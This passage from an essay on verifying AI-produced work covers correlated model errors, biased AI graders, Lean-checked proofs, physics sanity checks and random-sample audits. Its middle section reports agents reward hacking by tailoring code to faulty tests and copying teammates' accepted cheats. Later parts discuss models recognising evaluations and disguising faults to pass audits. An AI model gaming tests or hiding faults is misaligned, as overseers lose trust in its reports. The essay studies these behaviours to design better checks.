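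Ron and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for voting. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would be about 173.

The failures that survived the vote seem to come from one shared fault. No group failed more than 419 times, and the results fit a pattern in which about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. If so, a randomly chosen program would have the fault 37.5 percent of the time, and a group of three would have it in at least two members, enough to win the vote, 31 percent of the time. The observed share of groups with failures was 32 percent. Voting therefore barely reduced the shared fault, though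 it was extremely good at removing faults in individual programs.

### How often models share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a second collection of 349 models, tested on different questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

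Random choice is a low baseline for shared wrong answers, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this when comparing pairs of models by using the rest of their 38 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted, though the excess was much smaller than with the random baseline.

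In both of Kim, Garg and colleagues' question sets, models shared more errors when they came from the same company and when they were more accurate. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the roughly 3,000 questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Babbage concluded from only six shared errors that the Chinese logarithms came from Vlacq, so it is natural to suspect a hidden connection here too.

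Shared errors matter even more when one model grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. On two-option questions, for example, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent by chance. If they agree on 91 percent, which is halfway between 82 percent and complete agreement, their similarity is 0.5.

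All nine graders in that study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

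The same pattern appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave models from three companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) the same 400 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better. The models were right about 92 percent of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, which is 7.7 times as often as it would be if their errors were independent.

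Adding more models does not solve this. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Some of the "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements with the crowd, but human panels did much better on the same measure, at between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

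### What a second model removes

The earlier calculation for two human computers relied on a guess about how many errors had a common cause. For AI models, Hossain and colleagues' figures give the chance that a second model repeats the first one's error. Each of their questions had only two options, so two models that were both wrong must have given the same answer.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 results and 83 are wrong, which is the error rate the study's figures imply. A second model of the same quality repeats 64 percent of those errors, so 53 pass the check. If the two models' errors were independent, only 7 would pass. The table also includes a weaker model of the kind anyone can download and run. In the study, such models were wrong about 34 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. The figures in the last row are estimates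 from those two numbers.

| Check on 1,000 results | Wrong results accepted | Disagreements to settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 0 |
| Equally good model, independent errors | 7 | 152 |
| Equally good model, errors shared as measured | 53 | 60 |
| Weaker model | about 37 | about 350 |

Even if somebody settles every disagreement correctly, a second leading model removes only 36 percent of the errors. The weaker model removes more, but it also disagrees with about 300 correct results, and each of those disagreements takes time to settle.

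The two leading models agree on 940 of the 1,000 results, compared with 848 if their errors were independent. About 5.6 percent of the agreed results are wrong, compared with 0.8 percent if the errors were independent, though a user would probably find the higher agreement more reassuring. Malachy Hitchins was right to be suspicious when two of Maskelyne's computers agreed too well.

The 64 percent may be too high for many kinds of research. If the answer is a long number instead of a choice between two options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. As a rough guide, if they gave the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both were wrong, as in the first question set of Kim, Garg and colleagues, the number of errors that pass would fall from 53 to about 32.

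Mistakes in the answer key also make good models look more alike than they are. If the key is wrong on 2 percent of the questions and every model answers those correctly, 20 of the 53 shared errors are actually correct answers. The true rate of repetition is then 33 out of 63, or 52 percent. But on a second set of questions, about safety, the models were wrong much more often and repeated each other's errors 72 percent of the time.

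Better models would still share errors, as more careful human computers would. If both models made half as many errors and still shared 64 percent of them, about 27 errors would pass instead of 53.

### When one system sees another's work

All these figures are for models that answered separately. But AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own) often work in teams and read each other's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one agent cheats.

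The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were told not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents could open a file of their teammates' code, in which the system marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

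Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, but about 16,000 used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though by differing amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see one. The wording of the task also affected cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so.

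This resembles the spread of Vlacq's errors from table to table, except that table-makers copied the exact wrong digits, so Babbage could trace them. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated had picked up the idea but wrote its own code. A search for identical text would have found nothing, and someone might have mistaken the programs for independent work.

Table-makers copied errors unknowingly, and they normally used a correction if they read one. Telling AI agents that a cheat was unacceptable was less effective. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated anyway.

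The cheating also faded much faster than a printed error does. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation, at a rate of 70 percent compared with 32 percent otherwise. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, barely above the lower figure. Because these agents were breaking a rule, the results do not show how readily an honest mistake would spread.

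### Designing a better check

Repeated runs are a sensible place to start because they take little effort and remove random slips. Ding found agreement more useful for deciding where to spend further computing time than for deciding what to trust. Panels can also outperform each of their members, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judging setups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes but together still did better than any one alone.

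Combining models can make results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and that option often won the vote.

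Using a model from another family helps in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models on their main test, where correlations were 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. Changing only the random starting point of a model's training barely helped.

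A user can choose a second model by its behaviour instead of its maker. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou compressed both models' written answers into a single file. If that file is hardly larger than one model's answers compressed alone, the two models share many patterns. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, even though the researchers measured similarity and agreement on different questions.

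A different method should help more, for the same reason that a second route to the logarithm of 19 exposes an error in the logarithm of 3. The best evidence comes from AI systems that review papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test with errors planted in astrophysics papers. Two systems of different design, Skepthical and a structured setup of Claude Code, overlapped hardly more than expected by chance in which citation and numerical errors they caught. If one reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors and another independently catches 91 percent, together they miss only about 1.8 percent. It is unclear how much of the difference between the two systems came from the method and how much from the underlying models. The method does have to change, though, because rewriting the circle program in another language doesn't help if it still calculates the wrong circle.

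There is less evidence on using different data. The Colombian law paper recommends having models work from the legal sources, but it bases this on the models' shared errors, and the voting experiment did not test it. In software, the equivalent is a second specification. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification that every program was based on. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which two specifications were written independently and compared before programming began, which revealed faults that comparing the finished programs could not have exposed.

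Vaid's results are a strong reason to hide the first answer from a reviewing system, at least where a system could gain by cheating. In one experiment, 4 out of 60 agents cheated when working alone, and 12 out of 60 did so after seeing an anonymous piece of cheating code. Labelling the same code as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference, so hiding the author's name is not enough. A reviewer has to see the work at some point, but it can first answer the original question itself. Maskelyne had much the same rule for human computers.

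People are useful partly because their mistakes and concerns differ from a model's. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21 percent of the time, two human reviewers about 3 percent, and an AI and a human about 5 percent. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have led them to the same obvious points. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap in overall scores, with a correlation of 0.49 between two AI reviewers and 0.14 between human ones, though the comparison covered only 60 papers.

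People cannot check every result, but they can check a sample to estimate how many errors the models share, which Maskelyne's comparers could not do from their own work. The sample should come from the results on which the models agree, since someone will check the disagreements anyway. In the example above, 53 of the 940 agreed results are wrong. A person who correctly checks 100 of the 940, chosen at random, can expect to find five or six errors and has more than a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one agreed result in 1,000 were wrong, the same sample would have about a 10 percent chance of including an error.

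## Checking AI-produced proofs, calculations and experiments

People can redo only a small sample of what AI systems produce. The rest needs a check that takes much less work than the original and does not repeat its mistakes. Differencing was such a check for tables of smooth functions. Similar checks now exist for many mathematical proofs and some calculations, but for few experiments.

Without a quick checking method, checking can take longer than the work itself. Harvard (2026) describes a physics result that an OpenAI model proved in 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week going through the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing a paper about it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. At a week per paper, the same group would need about 14 years to get through them.

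### What Lean checks

A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a program can check against the basic rules of logic. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians. People used to write formal proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and was 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

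A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so users don't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. But the kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean statement lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

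Nobody could prove this version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose someone writes in Lean that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes have a difference of at most 2, but subtracts the larger prime from the smaller. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 and every other such difference equal 0. Lean would accept a short proof of this statement, which has almost nothing to do with twin primes.

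OpenAI's October release shows why readers need to check which statement the Lean code proves. According to Buzzard's post, about 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so this was not deception. Still, a reader who took Lean code as proof of the main theorem would have been wrong in about one case in eight.

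Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work, because it includes reading all the definitions behind it. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the objects in the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem false, but not against one that makes it easier to prove.

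In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven Lean specialists, including Avigad and Buzzard, support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition could cause such damage because the error would affect every theorem built on it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

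*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the proof's files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim, so people had to read very little to know what was proved. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.

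In ordinary notation, the statement is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1). Here n can again be 0, so the numbers −2(n + 1) are −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the zeros that the hypothesis is meant to leave out. The statement also excludes 1 because a Lean function must have a value everywhere, even though the zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics. A number theorist can check all this in a few minutes.

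The day after the proof was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages had then accepted the exported proof.

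A Lean file can also assume what it is supposed to prove by declaring it as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by listing the axioms behind the result, which were Lean's three standard ones. One of Sutherland's checks of the full proof took 28 minutes on a large machine, and another took just over three minutes. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, so checking the proof took far less time than finding it.

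Proof checkers can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding these bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of discoveries in the Lean kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked.

Running several checkers helps because a bug in one may be absent from the others. But separately written programs can share faults, as Knight and Leveson found, and a flaw in Lean's logic could affect every checker that implements it. Breitner's checker, con-leche, is a stronger safeguard because it comes with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Some circularity probably remains, since con-leche is built with Lean.

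Two programs did not accept the proof at first, though neither had found an error. An older version of con-leche did not support one kind of definition in the code, so it declined the proof. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, then passed them when Sutherland raised the limit.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model had found the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who checked the proof separately, also used Claude Code. Claude only operated the checking programs, and anyone with a big enough machine can run them again. Using Claude would have been a serious weakness if they had asked for its opinion of the proof instead.

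That condition excludes many people. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until the company lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed six checkers the next day (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Its statements are identical to the originals, so it doesn't further test what they mean, but mathematicians have far less to study.

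A checker does not show why a theorem is true, so people still have plenty to study. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers has 265 pages and leaves thirteen steps as unproved hypotheses. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

A long proof without Lean code is much harder to accept. Around the time of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. AI can therefore speed up ordinary reading, but if those readers had found nothing, that would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than a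 formal proof.

### Calculations

Most scientific calculations come without a formal proof, but many have to meet conditions that are easy to test. Suppose an AI system works out what happens when a ball of mass m, moving at speed v, hits a stationary ball of mass M head-on and no energy is lost. The correct final velocities are

(m − M)v/(m + M) for the first ball
2mv/(m + M) for the second.

With masses of 2 kg and 1 kg and a speed of 3 m/s, the two formulas give 1 m/s and 4 m/s. If the system writes 2M instead of 2m in the second formula, it gets 2 m/s.

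One test is to try a limiting case, an extreme or special case with a known answer. If the second ball is enormously heavy, it should hardly move, but the faulty formula gives it a speed of nearly 2v. Testing balls of equal mass would not reveal the error, because the faulty formula gives the right answer when m and M are the same.

Another test is to check a conserved total, such as momentum (mass times velocity), which should be the same before and after the collision. Here it starts at 2 × 3 = 6, but the faulty answer gives a final value of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. A different wrong answer, in which both balls move off at 2 m/s, would pass the momentum test but fail an energy test, because the energy falls from 9 joules to 6.

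A second method, which uses neither formula, can confirm the numbers. To someone moving at 2 m/s, the speed of the balls' common centre of mass, the balls approach at 1 and −2 m/s and bounce back at −1 and 2 m/s. Adding the 2 m/s back gives 1 and 4 m/s.

AI systems sometimes omit tests like these. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on which GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly accepted in all four attempts that a material was superconducting. The question allowed a limiting case in which electrons cannot move from site to site, so the material cannot superconduct. Trying that case would have exposed the error, but comparing the four attempts would have made the answer look more reliable because they all agreed.

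The model also misapplied a conservation argument to a question about a projectile that explodes in flight. It used the motion of the centre of mass to relate the fragments' landing positions, again in all four attempts. But the fragments can land at different times, so those positions do not describe the system at any one moment. On another question, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. Physical tests are little use against that kind of mistake, so somebody has to reread the question.

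Comparing an answer with an expert's is a good check if the expert worked independently. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research problems, each typically taking a world expert about a day or less. The researchers put specific values into the problems so that the answers were numbers, which are easy to compare and hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3.

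At first Astra seemed to have got several more wrong. But when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected ones. Like Maskelyne's comparers, the researchers had to work out which answer was wrong.

A matching answer can also be wrong if the expert and the model made the same mistake. A shared mistake is a little more likely here because some of the experts had used AI tools on their own problems. Still, answers of this kind are very unlikely to match by chance, so the 49 matches are strong evidence.

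Ansari and colleagues found even more faults in the answer keys and grading of older tests. They had physicists sort 308 apparent errors by AI models on six sets of questions:

| Source of the apparent error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or official answer | 194 |
| Faulty grading | 95 |
| The model | 19 |

One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18. Both are about 0.136P, so putting in a value for P would have shown they were equal. On four of the six sets, the physicists examined only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so they would not have found a wrong answer that matched an error in the official answer.

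A correct final number can also follow from an incomplete argument. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models credit for each part of a derivation. Five models fully solved between 49 and 68 percent of the problems that asked them to derive published results. On a second set of problems, which changed the original assumptions, tools helped four of the models, but missing arguments remained a problem. The problems differ from those in *TheoPhysEval*, so the scores are not directly comparable.

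Some physics is precise enough to check with the proof checker Lean. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* mentions that Joseph Tooby-Smith formalized a published stability result about Higgs particles in Lean and found an error in the original literature. Lean can check only the mathematics, so experiments are still needed to test whether the equations describe real particles.

### Experiments

Suppose one experiment finds that 20 percent of AI agents cheat on a task, and another finds that 45 percent cheat on a different task. The difference is 25 points, but nobody can say what it should have been. Like the entries in a star catalogue, separate findings have no fixed interval between them and no reason to follow a smooth curve, so differencing cannot reveal errors in them.

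Differencing can catch copying errors in the results of a single experiment that changes one condition in equal steps. Suppose a model's error rates after equal increments of training are 42, 35, 29, 24, 20 and 17 percent. The second differences are all 1. If someone copies 24 as 42, the second differences become 1, 19, −35 and 19, which makes the error obvious. But experimental results vary by chance. If each rate has a typical random error of 2 points, the second differences will vary by about 5, which is enough to hide a copying error of 2 or 3 points.

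For most findings, the easiest check is to run the original code on the original data. This catches numbers that were miscopied, invented, or produced by an earlier version of the program. But a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong result again, just as a mistake in a worksheet would if a second human computer followed it. A more independent check is to have someone who has not seen the original code write new code from the paper's description.

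A repeat with new data also tests whether the finding was a fluke, but chance makes the comparison less exact. In one experiment, 12 of Vaid's 60 agents cheated. If the true rate is 20 percent, a repeat with 60 new agents would usually produce 6 to 18 cheaters, so a count of 9 would not suggest an error in the first experiment.

New data are especially valuable when an AI system has tried many analyses. Suppose it tests 100 possible effects, none of them real, and keeps those that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. It will keep five on average. If it then has to predict those five effects in new data, with the same threshold, an average of only 0.25 effects will pass the test. Researchers need to record the predictions before they collect the new data, because otherwise the system can search those data for other effects.

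One way to test a checker, whether a person or an AI system, is to plant known errors in a set of results and see whether the checker finds them. *MedPhysBench* (2026) does this with medical-physics calculations and measures false alarms as well as detections. The test questions are generated from a secret key, which makes it hard for a model to have learned the answers beforehand. Anyone can recalculate the rates from the published records.

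When most results are correct, false alarms can outnumber real detections even if the checker rarely rejects a correct result. Suppose a checker finds 90 percent of planted errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct results. If 200 out of 10,000 results are faulty, it should flag 180 of those and 490 of the correct ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged results would be correct, but people would have to examine only 670 results instead of 10,000. The checker would miss about 20 faults, and perhaps more, since real errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

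All of this applies to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. For example, researchers can train a model to have a known hidden fault and see whether an auditing method finds it. This is a fair test of the method for faults of that kind, but a fault that arises on its own may look quite different.

Checking is harder if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and tells readers to consider the model's awareness of evaluations. OpenAI also identifies the tests it built after training. Those are better evidence because training cannot have targeted them, but a model that recognises tests in general might still recognise a new one.

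Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* separates empirical alignment research from conceptual work, such as arguments about how future systems might behave. Carlsmith thinks the conceptual work is harder to evaluate, because experiments and formal proofs usually can't settle such arguments. Asking more AI systems whether they agree is a poor substitute for these checks, since the systems may share the same mistake.

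### More papers than anyone can read

arXiv, the online archive where many scientists post papers before journals review them, has tried to limit the flood. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated papers, as Cole (2026) reported. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) carried doubts that the staff could enforce this on such a scale. It also pointed out that the archive exists to share papers quickly, rather than to check their quality.

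Some mistakes come to light quickly. OpenAI posted its 722 papers on GitHub and withdrew three of them within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. In a post on Xena, Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and says that none of the three papers had Lean code. The withdrawn papers are about 0.4 percent of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because, like an errata column, it counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

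### Auditing a random sample

A random sample gives a much better estimate. If a share p of all the results is faulty, the chance that n results picked at random include no faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of a large batch is faulty, a random sample of 300 results has a 4.9 percent chance of containing no faults. So if a careful audit of 300 random results finds none, up to about 1 percent of the batch could still be faulty, at 95 percent confidence. In a batch of 10,000, that is up to about 100 faulty results.

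| Results checked, none faulty | Share that could still be faulty |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 100 | 3.0 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number checked, so cutting it to a tenth means checking ten times as many results. The size of the batch hardly affects the limit unless the sample is a large part of the batch. Auditing 300 results therefore saves nearly all the work of checking a million, but less than half the work of checking 500. If the audit finds one fault in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

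These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If the auditor misses half of them, up to about 2 percent of all the results could be faulty even when a sample of 300 appears clean. Planting known errors in the sample can help to estimate how many faults the auditor misses. The audit can also be slow, since checking 300 results at a week each would take one person almost six years.

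A random sample is bad at finding rare errors, however serious they are. If 5 of 10,000 results contain a dangerous error, a sample of 300 has only a 14 percent chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95 percent would require checking about 4,500 results. The error rate also doesn't measure how much harm each error does, and one wrong safety result could matter more than 100 misprints.

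If the auditor picks the sample at random after the work is finished, a system that deliberately hides faults cannot put them where nobody will look, but it may be able to disguise them so that they pass the audit. The 300 clean results would then show only that the auditor had found nothing. Because a system might also work honestly whenever it can tell that an audit is likely, the sample should come from its ordinary work and not from a special test.

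It makes sense to spend some of the effort on the results that matter most. If 200 of the 10,000 results support many of the others, people can check all 200 and a random 300 from the rest. A mistake in one of those 200 could spread to every later result that uses it, as the planner's wrong value for log 3 did.
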